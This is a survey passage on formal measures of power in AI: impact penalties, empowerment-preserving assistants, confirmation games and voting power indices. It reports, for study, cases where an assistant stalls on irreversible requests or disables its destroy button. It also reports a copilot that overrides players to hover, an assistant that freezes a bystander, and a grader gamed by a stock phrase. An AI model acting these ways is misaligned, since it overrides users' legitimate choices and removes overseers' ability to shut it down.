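F(i) is the probability that the next task is *i*, and Vᵢ(s) is the optimal value of that task starting from s. Each task is to reach one state and gives a reward of 1 on arrival, so Vᵢ(s) is the same power of γ as in relative reachability. Krakovna and colleagues give every state the same probability of being the next goal. They argue that these simple tasks cover more complicated ones, since an agent that can still do a task with one vase and a task with another can usually do a task that involves both.

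D(s) is 1 if s is *terminal*, meaning that the current task ends there, and 1 − γ otherwise, because a discount rate of 0.9 can also represent a 10% chance that the task ends at each step. The agent then receives the value of the next task in proportion to the chance that it is about to begin. For an agent that stays in R forever, these amounts add up to what it would have received if the task had ended on arrival.

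A terminal state in this sense need not be an absorbing one. The agent's current task may be over while the door behind it is still open. At the junction, the average value of the next task is:

| Where the current task ends | Average value of the next task |
|---|---|
| J | 0.933 |
| R, with the door open | 0.903 |
| R, with the door locked | 0.333 |

If reaching R ends the episode, attainable utility preservation cannot distinguish a door that locks from one that stays open. Every auxiliary goal has zero value after the episode ends, so the penalty for reaching R is the same in both cases. With the future-task reward, entering R means giving up the difference between J and R, which is 0.03β if the door stays open and 0.6β if it locks. If entering R earns a reward of 1 and ends the task, the agent enters for any β below 33 if the door stays open and below 1.67 if it locks.

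Potential power therefore still matters after the agent has succeeded, because an achievement goal doesn't distinguish good positions to finish in from bad ones. The future-task reward adds that distinction from outside the goal, on behalf of whoever sets the next task. In the story behind POWER, the agent can move to a better position while it waits between tasks, but this agent has no free time, so it has to finish its task in a good position.

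As with POWER, an agent in a locked R still gets some credit (0.333 here) for a task that it would complete without doing anything.

In its basic form, the reward again encourages interference. Suppose a junction has only one locked room, and the agent will end up in that room by default. The agent has a reason to resist unless the next task is at least ten times as likely to be in the room as at the junction. To prevent this, Krakovna and her co-authors add an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy since the start. The real agent gets credit for a future task only when both agents have reached the goal, so it gains nothing from keeping open an option that would have closed anyway.

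If the reference agent stands at J, the real agent's total in R falls from 0.333 to 0.3, because it has to wait one step for the reference agent to arrive. The shortfall compared with J is then 0.633, which equals the relative reachability penalty. The paper proves that the two methods give the same incentives in a deterministic world. It mainly contributes a reason for the penalty, along with a rule for what happens when a task ends.

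The experiments compared four agents. The figures are the average number of unwanted events per episode:

| Extra reward | Sushi taken off the belt | Vase broken | Box pushed into the corner | Side effects while collecting two coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| For future tasks, without a baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For future tasks, with a baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

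The coin level is the closest to the locked room, because coins disappear when collected, which makes the task irreversible however the agent does it. The agent rewarded for being able to return loses that reward as soon as it collects a coin. The reward then gives it no reason to avoid other irreversible changes, so it pushes boxes against the walls to save time. The future-task agent loses only the options that involve the coins, so it still walks around the boxes.

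In each case, the researchers searched for the highest β at which the agent still completed its task. This keeps the extra reward from preventing completion, but it works only because they could retrain the agent for every value they tried. The exact method ran out of memory on a level with three coins. A neural-network approximation averaged about one side effect on that level, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward.

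This method's baseline runs from the start of the task, so offsetting remains possible. If success ends the task, the agent has no steps left to undo the result. Otherwise, the method depends on a task reward that lasts as long as the result does. The formula also includes only one future task, so the agent gets no credit for being able to do a third task after the second.

Later work in robotics applies a similar idea to reversible tasks. In an example from *Anticipatory Planning* (2023), a robot has to move one block to a red region and then another to a blue region. A planner that considers only the first task puts a third block in the blue region, and the robot has to move it again before it can do the second task. A planner that also counts the expected cost of future tasks puts the third block somewhere else, even though this makes the first task slightly longer.

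Turner takes a different approach in his dissertation, where he describes avoiding side effects as a game between a person and an agent. The agent doesn't know the true goal until the person reveals it. Until then, it should maximise its expected performance over the goals the person might have. This needs no separate penalty, so the agent is not penalised merely for succeeding. Whether it should take an irreversible step then depends on how sure it is of what the person wants. At the junction with a single wait and two possible goal rooms, the agent should again enter R early only if R is more than 90% likely to be the right room.

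## Assistants that protect a person's power while carrying out requests

Impact penalties discourage an agent from destroying options, and a related line of research rewards an assistant for giving a person more of them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recount that Salge and Polani proposed a substitute for Asimov's laws of robotics in 2017. It combines three empowerment heuristics, one of which keeps the human's empowerment high. An assistant that gives a person more options doesn't have to know what the person wants, because having more options helps with most goals.

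An assistant that maximises a person's empowerment has a reason to stall when the person asks for something irreversible. Suppose a person is standing at the junction J, and only the assistant can open the doors to L and R. If the person asks to go into R and the assistant opens the door, the person's empowerment falls from 1.585 bits to 0. The same conflict arises if someone asks the assistant to delete a file for good or sell their house. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, describe this kind of conflict as perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment. Their example is a family that decides to have a child, which leaves it with far fewer choices of where to go on holiday. An assistant should not prevent people from having children for that reason.

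But stalling protects the person's power less than it seems to, because the person at J can choose among three places only if the assistant will open a door when asked. A measure of the person's power should therefore account for what the assistant will do.

### Counting the goals a person can attain

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that does this. They treat a goal as a set of states, namely those in which the person has what they wanted. For each possible goal, the person has a *goal-attainment capability*, C:

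- If the current state already meets the goal, C = 1.
- If the world has come to an end without meeting the goal, C = 0.
- Otherwise, C = γ × the expected value of C in the next state.

Here γ is the person's discount rate, so C is the probability of attaining the goal, discounted for delay. POWER assumes the best policy for every goal, but this expectation uses a model of how the person would behave with that goal, including their mistakes. It also uses the policy the assistant actually follows, so a door that the assistant will never open does not increase C.

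The person's *individual power* in state s combines the capabilities for all possible goals:

I(s) = log₂ of the sum over goals of C(s)^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which gives more weight to goals the person can attain reliably. For example, with ζ = 1, someone who can attain either of two goals for certain and someone who has a 50% chance at each of four would both have 1 bit of power. With ζ = 2, the first person still has 1 bit and the second has 0.

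Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2 for symmetry. If a person can choose freely among *k* outcomes, their power is log₂ *k*, and if the outcome is fixed in advance, their power is 0. If a fair lottery picks among the *k* outcomes whatever the person does, their power is −log₂ *k* when ζ = 2.

At the junction, take one goal for each place, ζ = 2, γ = 0.9 and an assistant that obeys immediately:

| | Person at J | Person in R |
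|---|---|---|
| Capability to be at J | 1 | 0 |
| Capability to be in L | 0.9 | 0 |
| Capability to be in R | 0.9 | 1 |
| Sum of squares | 2.62 | 1 |
| Individual power | 1.39 bits | 0 bits |

The person loses all 1.39 bits by going in, but the loss stops at 0. Two of the paper's axioms guarantee this. One requires an attained goal to score exactly 1, and an unattained goal to score less because it may stop mattering while the person waits. The other requires every state to meet at least one possible goal. Together they keep the sum from falling below 1, so power can't be negative. (The lottery that scores −log₂ *k* breaks the second axiom, because its starting state meets no goal.)

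If the measure left out the attained goal, as POWER leaves out the current reward, the person's power at J would fall to log₂ 1.62, or 0.70 bits. In R the sum would be 0, so the person's power would be minus infinity. An assistant that maximised this version would accept any finite loss to keep the person out of the room.

The measure counts the attained goal regardless of which room the person wanted, so counting it isn't credit for success. A person who ends up in L by mistake also has 0 bits, since L meets the goal of being in L.

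The result also depends on the list of goals. A goal can be any set of states, such as "be in one of the two rooms". If the list contains all seven combinations of the three places, the person has 2.68 bits at J and 2 bits in R, so going in reduces their power by 0.68 bits instead of 1.39. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that someone could distort the measure by dividing some goals more finely than others. One remedy they consider is to make each single state a goal, as in the table, but the result then depends on how finely the model divides the world into states.

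Because the measure accounts for mistakes, adding options can lower a person's measured power. Heitzig and Potham model a person who chooses less reliably when there are more options. This person's power is highest with about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β measures how reliably they choose. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, this is about 19 options. An assistant that maximised ordinary empowerment would instead offer as many options as it could.

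For a population, Heitzig and Potham combine everyone's individual power:

P = −log₂ of the sum over people of 2^(−ξI)

A higher ξ (xi) gives more protection to the people with the least power. With ξ = 1, if one person falls from 1 bit to 0, no gain to another person who also starts with 1 bit can make up for it. The assistant adds up P over time and tends to choose actions that lead to a higher total. It chooses with some randomness, in case the measure misses an important aspect of power.

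Heitzig and Potham want this strong protection because their main concern is that AI will disempower people. But someone who asks to go into R is asking to give up what the formula protects most. The formula counts that loss the same whether they chose to go in or somebody pushed them.

### Asking for confirmation

Heitzig and Potham expect their assistant to check before it does anything irreversible, since the person may have given the order by mistake. They analyze this in a small game. A person wants either A or B, and the assistant will do only one of them. Before the person gives any order, the assistant commits to a number *k*, and it will act once the person has given an order and confirmed it *k* − 1 times. Each time the person answers, they make a mistake with probability ε. If they fail to confirm the order, the game starts again.

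The person's capability for the goal they have is then:

C = γᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ / (1 − γᵏ(1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ))

The numerator covers the case where every answer is correct in the first round. The denominator adds the later rounds that follow a failed confirmation. With a 10% error rate and a discount rate of 0.99, the results are:

| Times the person must give the order | Chance of the wrong action | Average number of steps | Capability |
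|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.1 | 0.958 |

Asking a second time prevents most of the mistakes. Asking a third time prevents a few more, but the harm from the delay outweighs that benefit. The assistant therefore asks for one confirmation and then obeys. Heitzig and Potham (2025) reported two confirmations for the same error and discount rates in an earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, but the formula in the 2026 paper gives one.

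The best number of confirmations rises and then falls as the error rate increases. At 1% the assistant obeys immediately, and at 30% it asks for two confirmations. At 48% it asks for only one, because the person now so often fails to confirm an order they meant. The best number also depends on the discount rate. With the rate of 0.9 used at the junction, the assistant obeys immediately even if the error rate is 10%, since the capability is 0.81 without a confirmation and 0.77 with one.

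An assistant that maximised ordinary empowerment would have no reason to ask, because that measure doesn't allow for human error.

The game treats all mistakes alike, which is one of its weaknesses. Doing B instead of A gives a capability of 0 for A, whether B is the wrong sandwich or the wrong operation, so the number of confirmations is the same in both cases. A fuller model could include what the person can do afterwards, which would make some mistakes worse than others.

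*DelegationBench* (2026) tests whether current AI models take such differences into account. A model receives a user's instruction and a proposed action, and it can act, ask for approval ("May I permanently delete this file?"), request a missing fact or refuse. The benchmark includes 48 pairs of scenarios that differ in only one feature, such as how much harm a mistake would do or whether the user asked for something narrower.

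### Why the assistant obeys at all

Heitzig and Potham answer that the person could not otherwise attain the goal. If the assistant at the junction always refuses to open the doors, the person's capabilities at J are 1, 0 and 0, so their power is 0 bits, the same as in a locked room. An assistant that obeys gives them 1.39 bits. The measure therefore doesn't count potential power that the person will never be allowed to exercise.

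This argument compares whole policies in advance, and it is much weaker once the person has made a request. Suppose the assistant usually obeys, and the person now asks for R. Obeying leaves them with 0 bits of power from the next step on, while refusing once leaves them at J with most of their 1.39 bits. The assistant faces the same comparison at every later request. An assistant that always picks the better next state therefore never opens the door, so the person at J has no power.

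A deadline would hardly help, because the assistant would stall until the last request and then be indifferent. Randomness helps a little, since the assistant sometimes opens the door by chance. If the assistant looks one step ahead, with a maximisation strength of 5 and all the other weights in the formula at 1, it grants about 11% of requests, and the person has 0.59 bits at J.

The confirmation game avoids this problem because the assistant binds itself before it hears the order. It can then no longer refuse "just this once", which gives the person their power at the start.

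Heitzig and Potham also prove a more general result about commitments, for a single, perfectly rational person who thinks the assistant might take any action it hasn't ruled out. If the assistant can commit in advance to the policy that maximises the person's long-term power, it does at least as well as it would without committing, and usually better. Here the person gains because they can plan around what the assistant will do.

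For example, suppose the assistant offers two unlabelled buttons, one for each room. A person who wants R has to guess, so their capability for R is 0.45, as is their capability for L. Their power at J is 0.49 bits. If the assistant labels the buttons and must honour the labels, the person's power at J rises to 1.39 bits.

The proof assumes that the best policy is also the one the assistant would follow without a commitment. This assumption fails at the junction, where the best policy is to obey but the assistant would stall without a commitment. A commitment is worth more there than the proof implies, because it changes what the assistant does as well as what the person expects.

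The 2025 paper uses a different method to give the assistant a reason to commit. It models the person as expecting the worst action the assistant has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption for the incentive it creates, not because it is realistic.

Like the car buyer, the assistant gives up options when it commits, but losing them does not lower its score, because its objective measures only the person's power.

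This assistant will often make one irreversible request impossible, namely a request to destroy it. Heitzig and Potham give it a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. In their numerical example, the person has 100 bits of power with the assistant's help and 90 without it, and the assistant is patient. If the person is unlikely to press pause (a chance below about 1 in 11 at each opportunity), the assistant leaves that button working. It disables the destroy button unless there is almost no chance that the person will use it, because destruction would end its help permanently, while a pause would only interrupt it.

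Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether this behaviour is undesirable, because it occurs only when it would increase human power as they measure it. This condition offers little reassurance to someone who wants to destroy the assistant because they think its measurements are wrong.

### Experiments with doors, landers and kitchens

The 2026 paper contains no experiments, but the 2025 paper tests an earlier version of the objective on a small grid. A person wants to reach a square behind a locked door that they cannot open. The assistant isn't given the person's goal, so it treats every open square as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This helped the person finish, but only because finishing required more options. The experiment doesn't include a door that locks behind the person.

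Du and colleagues had run a similar test in 2020, in which heavy blocks trapped a simulated person and the assistant could move them. They compared an assistant that increased the person's empowerment with assistants that tried to infer the person's goal. These are the results over 100 trials with the person in the centre of the grid and a block on each side:

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
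|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every cell in the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further information. The empowerment assistant avoided this mistake, but the person took longer to reach the goal because the assistant didn't clear the most direct route.

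Du and colleagues' second experiment is closer to the locked room. In the game Lunar Lander, a player steers a spacecraft onto a landing site, and landing ends the flight. An AI copilot can override the player's controls but cannot see where the site is. The copilot earned reward for successful landings and a bonus for keeping the craft controllable, which the researchers estimated from how widely ten random flights spread out. Twenty people played 50 rounds with this copilot and 50 with one that had no bonus. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it.

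The bonus helped because a slower, more stable craft is easier to land. Du and colleagues had tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 in simulations and settled on 0.001. At a low weight, the copilot helped people land. When the weight was too high, it tended to override the player and hover, preventing a landing because the player would have no options left once the craft was on the ground.

Random flights give a crude estimate of empowerment and work poorly in larger environments. Myers and colleagues replaced them with *effective empowerment*, the information that the person's current action carries about a later state, given how the person and the assistant actually behave. A neural network learns to estimate it from experience. In a version of the block world with more obstacles, their assistant did far better than the 2020 method, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

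They also tested it in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The person was a model trained to imitate human players. The scores below are rewards for the cooking task, which the empowerment assistants never saw:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | 2020 method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
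| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the ring-shaped Overcooked kitchen, the assistant waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full. It did this because following the person's lead gave their actions more effect. The assistant also helped with the cooking, but serving a dish in this game doesn't use up the cook's future options, since there is always another dish to make.

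Myers and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, effective empowerment sets a minimum for the average reward of a sufficiently patient person. One assumption, that the person can eventually reach every state, holds at the junction but not in a locked room. The average covers all the goals the person might have, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the assistant will help with the goal they have now.

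### Leaving decisions to a programmer

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. Such assistants often write a long block that starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. The paper's assistant is meant to write the obvious parts and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

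To train it, the researchers take a finished program and cut it off at a random point. A language model then estimates how predictable the rest of the text is. The assistant learns to write the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold. Writing predictable text gives the programmer little influence over the program, so they lose little by leaving it to the assistant.

Unpredictability is only an upper limit on influence. A variable's name can be hard to guess and make no difference to what the program does. The assistant would still stop there as if choosing the name were an important decision.

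The researchers first tested the assistant on 554 programming problems, with another language model in the role of the programmer. With the smallest assistant model, the share of problems solved on the first attempt was more than double that of the best alternative. They then ran a study with 18 people, who spent 15 minutes with this assistant and 15 minutes with an untrained one that wrote at most 20 tokens (pieces of words) at a time:

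| | Empowerment assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The results from real programmers concern preferences and editing, while the evidence that the assistant helps people solve more problems comes from simulated programmers.

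The threshold also differed widely between the two tests. In the simulations, the assistant wrote only text with a total probability of at least about 80%. For the human study, the researchers lowered this to about 6% because people in a pilot study tended to prefer the lower threshold, which let the assistant write less predictable text.

A programmer can reject a suggestion or delete it later, so this assistant never has to carry out an irreversible request. It protects the programmer's decisions on the opposite principle to the copilot that hovers, by doing the routine work between decisions so that the next one comes sooner.

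### Requests to decide and harm to bystanders

Sometimes a person asks the assistant to make a decision for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, treats this as a possible form of disempowerment. If a user asks the model Claude to make a value judgement for them, the study counts a direct answer as disempowering, but not a refusal, a request for consent or a reply that points the user back to their own values. As with the locked room, protecting the user's power may mean not doing what they asked.

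The researchers wrote 360 test prompts of this kind to examine a *preference model*, which predicts the responses people like and serves as a training signal for assistants. The model did not strongly prefer disempowering responses, although raw user feedback had suggested that it would. The researchers still doubt that ordinary preference training is enough, because it may mostly capture users' satisfaction at the time, and they propose adding empowerment to the training signal.

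Building such assistants would require a better way to recognise empowerment in text. The study's automatic grader sometimes rated the same advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". An assistant that learned from such a grader could score well by adding the phrase while still making the decision for the user.

Assistants can also reduce the power of people who asked for nothing. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes. The assistant learned either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. Yang and colleagues then checked whether the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each level of ability:

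| What the assistant can do | Bystander loses empowerment: empowerment assistant | Bystander loses empowerment: goal-inferring assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

These rates count any loss, however small. The difference between the two assistants is statistically significant only in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander so often because it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The empowerment assistant already expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to interfere. But the empowerment assistant did harm in other ways. In one layout it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then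 stood on the goal for the rest of the episode.

The reachability measures used in the impact penalties could miss some of these losses, because a place may remain reachable even when the assistant, not the bystander, decides whether the bystander gets there.

As a possible remedy, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 110 layouts, and the ordinary empowerment assistant had harmed the bystander in 106 of them. In those 106, the new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the reward the user earned by reaching goals, so the bystander kept more options partly because the assistant helped the user less.

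## Success without power, and power that is never used

A bystander who reaches a goal because an assistant happened to clear the way is lucky, while one who clears it alone has power, even though both end up in the same place. The political theorist Brian Barry used this distinction in the title of a 1980 article, "Is it Better to be Powerful or Lucky?" Barry defined power as an individual's "ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been" in the direction the individual desires (quoted in *Power and Luck*, 2012).

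Suppose a voter lives under a dictator and happens to share his views. She gets every law she wants, but the laws would be the same if she wanted something else. Braham (2004), in *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success*, calls getting what one wants *success* and gives the example of a slave whose preferences perfectly track the master's, who always succeeds but may have no power.

### How much of success is luck

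A voter is *decisive* if she could change the result by changing her own vote. When everyone votes yes or no independently, each with probability 1/2, there is a simple relation between decisiveness and success. Write *d* for the chance that the other votes leave the result up to her. If they do, she gets her way. If they don't, the others have already settled the result, and she agrees with it half the time by chance. So:

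success = *d* + (1 − *d*) × 1/2 = 1/2 + 1/2 × *d*

With three voters and majority rule, a voter is decisive when the other two disagree, which happens half the time, so each voter's success (the chance that the outcome matches her vote) is 3/4. A voter whose vote can never matter still has a success of 1/2. Success therefore counts outcomes she did not influence, just as POWER counts the mean reward of an agent in a locked room.

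| Voter | Decisiveness | Success |
|---|---|---|
| One of three under majority rule | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| A voter whose vote can never matter | 0 | 1/2 |
| The dictator | 1 | 1 |
| A voter who always agrees with the dictator | 0 | 1 |

The first three rows fit the formula, which makes success look like decisiveness on a different scale. That may be why studies of voting often treated success as secondary. The last row doesn't fit because the voter's views are not independent of the dictator's.

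If she cares only about which laws pass, she is better off with luck than with a fair share of power, because her success would fall from 1 to 3/4 on a committee with two independent colleagues. But a seat on the committee would protect her if her views and the dictator's differed. If she agreed with him only with probability *q*, her success under him would be *q*, so she should prefer the committee when *q* is below 3/4.

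A measure that looks only at outcomes gives the voter and the dictator the same score, since the same laws satisfy both. A longer record of outcomes wouldn't help, because it would look the same whether the voter's views happened to match the dictator's, she had learned to want whatever he wanted, or he consulted her before every decision and did as she asked. She has a great deal of power if he does as she asks, but none if their views just happen to match. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what he would have done if she had wanted something else.

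Keith Dowding uses the term *systematic luck* for groups that reliably get more of what they want because of the kind of society they live in. *Power and Luck* argues that the limits of Barry's and Dowding's rational-choice approach become particularly clear when they try to separate power from luck. The two are hard to separate when, for example, a government keeps taxes low because it fears that business owners will leave. The owners get their way without doing anything, but the outcome depends on what they want, so "lucky" seems the wrong word for them.

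### Whether an index may use preferences

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara sit on a committee that decides by majority rule. Ann and Ben always agree, and Cara votes independently. Ann's success is 1 and Cara's is 1/2, although the rules give each of them one vote. Cara's vote never changes a result. It is unclear whether she has less power than the others or just worse luck.

A *power index* measures each voter's ability to affect the result. The Banzhaf index, a classical example, is the share of all the ways the other members could vote in which the voter is decisive. Cara's index is 1/2 because Ann and Ben could disagree, even though they never do. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, distinguish this a priori power from actual voting power and discuss the objection that it is worthless.

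Around 2000, critics of the classical indices began to build new ones that include the voters' preferences and strategies. In one of their examples, a bill needs the support of the federal government and at least one of two provinces. The Banzhaf index is 3/4 for the government and 1/4 for each province. Now suppose the government can make a province a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A province that cares only about its share of the spoils will accept a tiny share, because refusing would leave it with even less. The critics concluded that the provinces have practically no power.

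In another example, a seven-member committee needs five votes to pass a bill. The members are ordered from left to right. The four furthest right want the bill, and the third from the left is indifferent. Each member has a Banzhaf index of 15/64. The critics count only the indifferent member's vote, since no one else in the five-vote majority has a reason to withhold theirs.

Braham and Manfred Holler rejected this reasoning in a 2005 article that is also a chapter of Braham's dissertation. They hold that power is a generic ability to affect outcomes, so a measure of someone's power must ignore that person's preferences. Their best argument is that being unwilling to do something is different from being unable to do it. They imagine Robinson Crusoe with a solar-powered laptop that holds a film of a Wagner opera. Crusoe hates Wagner and will never play the film, but it would be absurd to say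 that he can't. In the same way, a province that always accepts the offer can still refuse it.

Braham and Holler therefore define power in terms of the *game form*, which lists the players, their possible moves and the resulting outcomes, but not the players' preferences. The United States Congress has the power to override a veto by a two-thirds majority even if the president never vetoes anything. Leaving out moves an agent doesn't want to make would commit Morriss's exercise fallacy. If a phobia makes a move truly impossible for someone, Braham and Holler remove it from that person's list of moves, which makes it a different game.

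Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, reply that what a person wants can change what others let them do. Their example is Muammar Gaddafi, then the ruler of Libya. What his oil money could buy depended on how other governments thought he wanted to use imported chemicals and engineering parts. When he appeared to change his mind, the United States changed its response, which changed his options.

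Suppose a guard at the junction J lets an agent into L only if he trusts it there. He trusts an agent that has no interest in L, so that agent can choose among all three places. An agent that wants to burn L down, and has said so, can choose only between J and R. Napel and Widgrén are right that the second agent has less power because of what it wants. But the first agent loses no power by having no interest in L, since it could still go in. An agent's preferences can therefore affect its power through other people's reactions, even if the measure counts moves the agent would never choose.

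Napel and Widgrén describe a calculation of this kind as one of several options. The first step is to predict how everyone else will behave, given what they expect of the agent. The second is to consider every outcome the agent could then bring about, whether or not the agent wants it. Napel and Widgrén concede that some of these outcomes are possible only because the agent would surprise the others.

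A defender of the preference-free view could answer that L is closed because of what the guard believes, and that he would also turn away a harmless agent he mistook for an arsonist. This answer works as long as the guard can be wrong, but it fails if he reads minds and opens L only to agents that don't want to enter. An agent could then enter only while it had no wish to, which would hardly count as a power under Barry's definition, since that definition refers to the direction the agent desires.

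Napel and Widgrén also deny that there is a sharp line between what people can't do and what they won't do. One person avoids lifts because of a phobia, another because they want the exercise, and there are many degrees of aversion in between. They quote Hume, who felt no more in danger from an armed enemy who feared the magistrate than from one in chains. An enemy in chains might also escape, so the danger in both cases depends on how likely an attack is. Napel and Widgrén propose weighting each situation by its likelihood, with zero weight for situations that rational players would never bring about.

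These weights make sense for other people's behaviour, and they give Cara a score of 0. They are a problem if they also depend on how likely an agent is to make its own moves. An agent at J that is certain to enter R would then be counted as having no power over where it goes, the same result that made actual information flow a poor measure of control.

The right figure for Cara depends on the purpose. Someone judging the committee's rules, which may outlast its present members, should use 1/2. A lobbyist with a vote to win next week should use 0 and spend their money on Ann or Ben.

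Felsenthal and Machover's distinction between two notions of voting power also makes the case of the two provinces less puzzling. One notion is influence over the result, and the other is the share of a prize that a voter can expect to win. The government's offer leaves the provinces with almost no share of the prize, but they can still vote no. Braham and Holler add that the size of that share depends on what the provinces know. If neither can see whether the other has refused, a province may be able to hold out for more.

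Braham and Holler (2005) continued the dispute with a rejoinder, *Power and Preferences Again*, in the same journal later that year. In *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index*, Schmidtchen and Steunenberg (2011) defended an index they had developed earlier, which combines preferences, decision rules and strategic behaviour. Napel and Widgrén had objected to this index because it treats a player's average satisfaction with the results as power. If such an index allowed two people's views to coincide, it would give the lucky voter the same score as the dictator she agrees with. *Voting Power*, a later survey by Napel (2017), covers the classical indices and ways to analyse influence in richer settings than yes-or-no votes.

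### A partner who never does any harm

Hume's enemy also raises the question of whether a person has less power because someone else could harm them but never will. The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), argues that such a person is less free. He defines freedom as *non-domination*, so people are unfree if somebody can interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that never happens. On a simpler view, they are unfree only if somebody actually interferes. Interference is arbitrary if it is up to the person who interferes and nothing forces that person to respect the other's interests. On Pettit's definition, a slave is unfree even if a kind master lets him do as he pleases all his life. Braham summarizes this by saying that for Pettit the absence of obstacles must be "robust".

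Hume's enemy is a less clear case than the kind master, because the law restrains the enemy but not the master. If the law restrains the enemy reliably, Hume has little to complain about on Pettit's view.

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, measure this kind of power among artificial agents that work together. A partner's power over an agent is the most the agent could lose if the partner made one hostile move and then went back to normal:

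power = expected return if the partner acts as usual − lowest expected return if the partner changes one move

They then subtract λ times this power from the agent's reward, where λ says how much the agent should care about it. In their attack–defence game, two players each choose once between X, Y and Z. A player who chooses X gets 3 if the partner cooperates by choosing X or Y, and 0 if the partner attacks with Z. A player who chooses Y gets 2 whatever the partner does. With a cooperative partner, the scores are therefore:

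- X: 3 − 3λ, because the partner could take away all 3
- Y: 2, because the partner could take away nothing

The cautious option scores higher when λ is above 1/3. If the partner never attacks, a measure based only on outcomes will always rank X higher, because X yields a reward of 3 instead of 2 and no one is harmed.

The penalty also equals the expected loss if the partner attacks with probability λ, since the expected reward for X is then (1 − λ) × 3 + λ × 0 = 3 − 3λ. Li and Dennis prove a version of this for longer games, where an adversary may take control of a partner for one randomly chosen step. The possible loss of 3 doesn't depend on how trustworthy the partner is, but the agent is as cautious as if it thought there was some risk of betrayal. Pettit's complaint about the kind master would remain even if that risk were zero, but an agent that treats λ as an estimate of the risk will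 ignore the possible loss from a partner it fully trusts.

Because the measure starts from what the partner usually does, it counts only the harm that the partner is holding back. Oddly, this means that a partner who always attacks has no power, since one more hostile move would make nothing worse, while a perfectly cooperative partner has the most. Li and Dennis discuss a related case in which everything one player could do would harm another by the same amount. They say that the first player has no power over the second because the harm is inevitable.

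Suppose a partner could push the agent into L at the junction, before the agent moves, but never does. For an agent with the maintenance goal of being in R, entering R is worth 9 and a push into L would reduce that to 0, so the partner's power over the agent is 9. Once the agent is in R, this power drops to 0 because the partner can no longer affect it. Being locked in R removes the agent's other options, but it also means the agent no longer depends on the partner's goodwill.

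The penalty has to apply in every state, including states the agents reach only if something goes wrong. If it applied only at the start, an agent would become more trusting after being betrayed once, because its model doesn't allow for a second betrayal. Li and Dennis point out that this is the opposite of what anyone would want.

They tested the idea in the cooking game Overcooked, with one cook who has only onions and another who has only tomatoes. Each cook can use a distant private pot or a closer one that they share, and a wrong ingredient ruins a soup. The two make nine soups if one of them uses the shared pot and eight if both keep to their own. In a second version, the ingredients are chemicals and mixing them causes an explosion that costs 100,000 points. The researchers used a λ of 0.25 in the first version and 0.0001 in the second:

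| Version and training | Task reward | Partner's power over the first cook | Partner's power over the second cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup, task reward only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| Soup, with the power penalty | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |
| Explosives, task reward only | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| Explosives, with the power penalty | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

In both versions, the agents gave up about a tenth of their task reward. The cooks share a reward, so neither has a reason to spoil the other's work. A comparison of outcomes would therefore show only the drop in reward. In the version with explosives, the penalty reduced the possible loss roughly a thousandfold.

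Li and Dennis also tried training the agents with occasional hostile moves instead of a penalty, which in theory should have much the same effect. But when only one move in 10,000 was hostile, the agents rarely encountered the harm such moves could cause, and they still had a great deal of power over each other at the end of training.

### An adviser that can only talk

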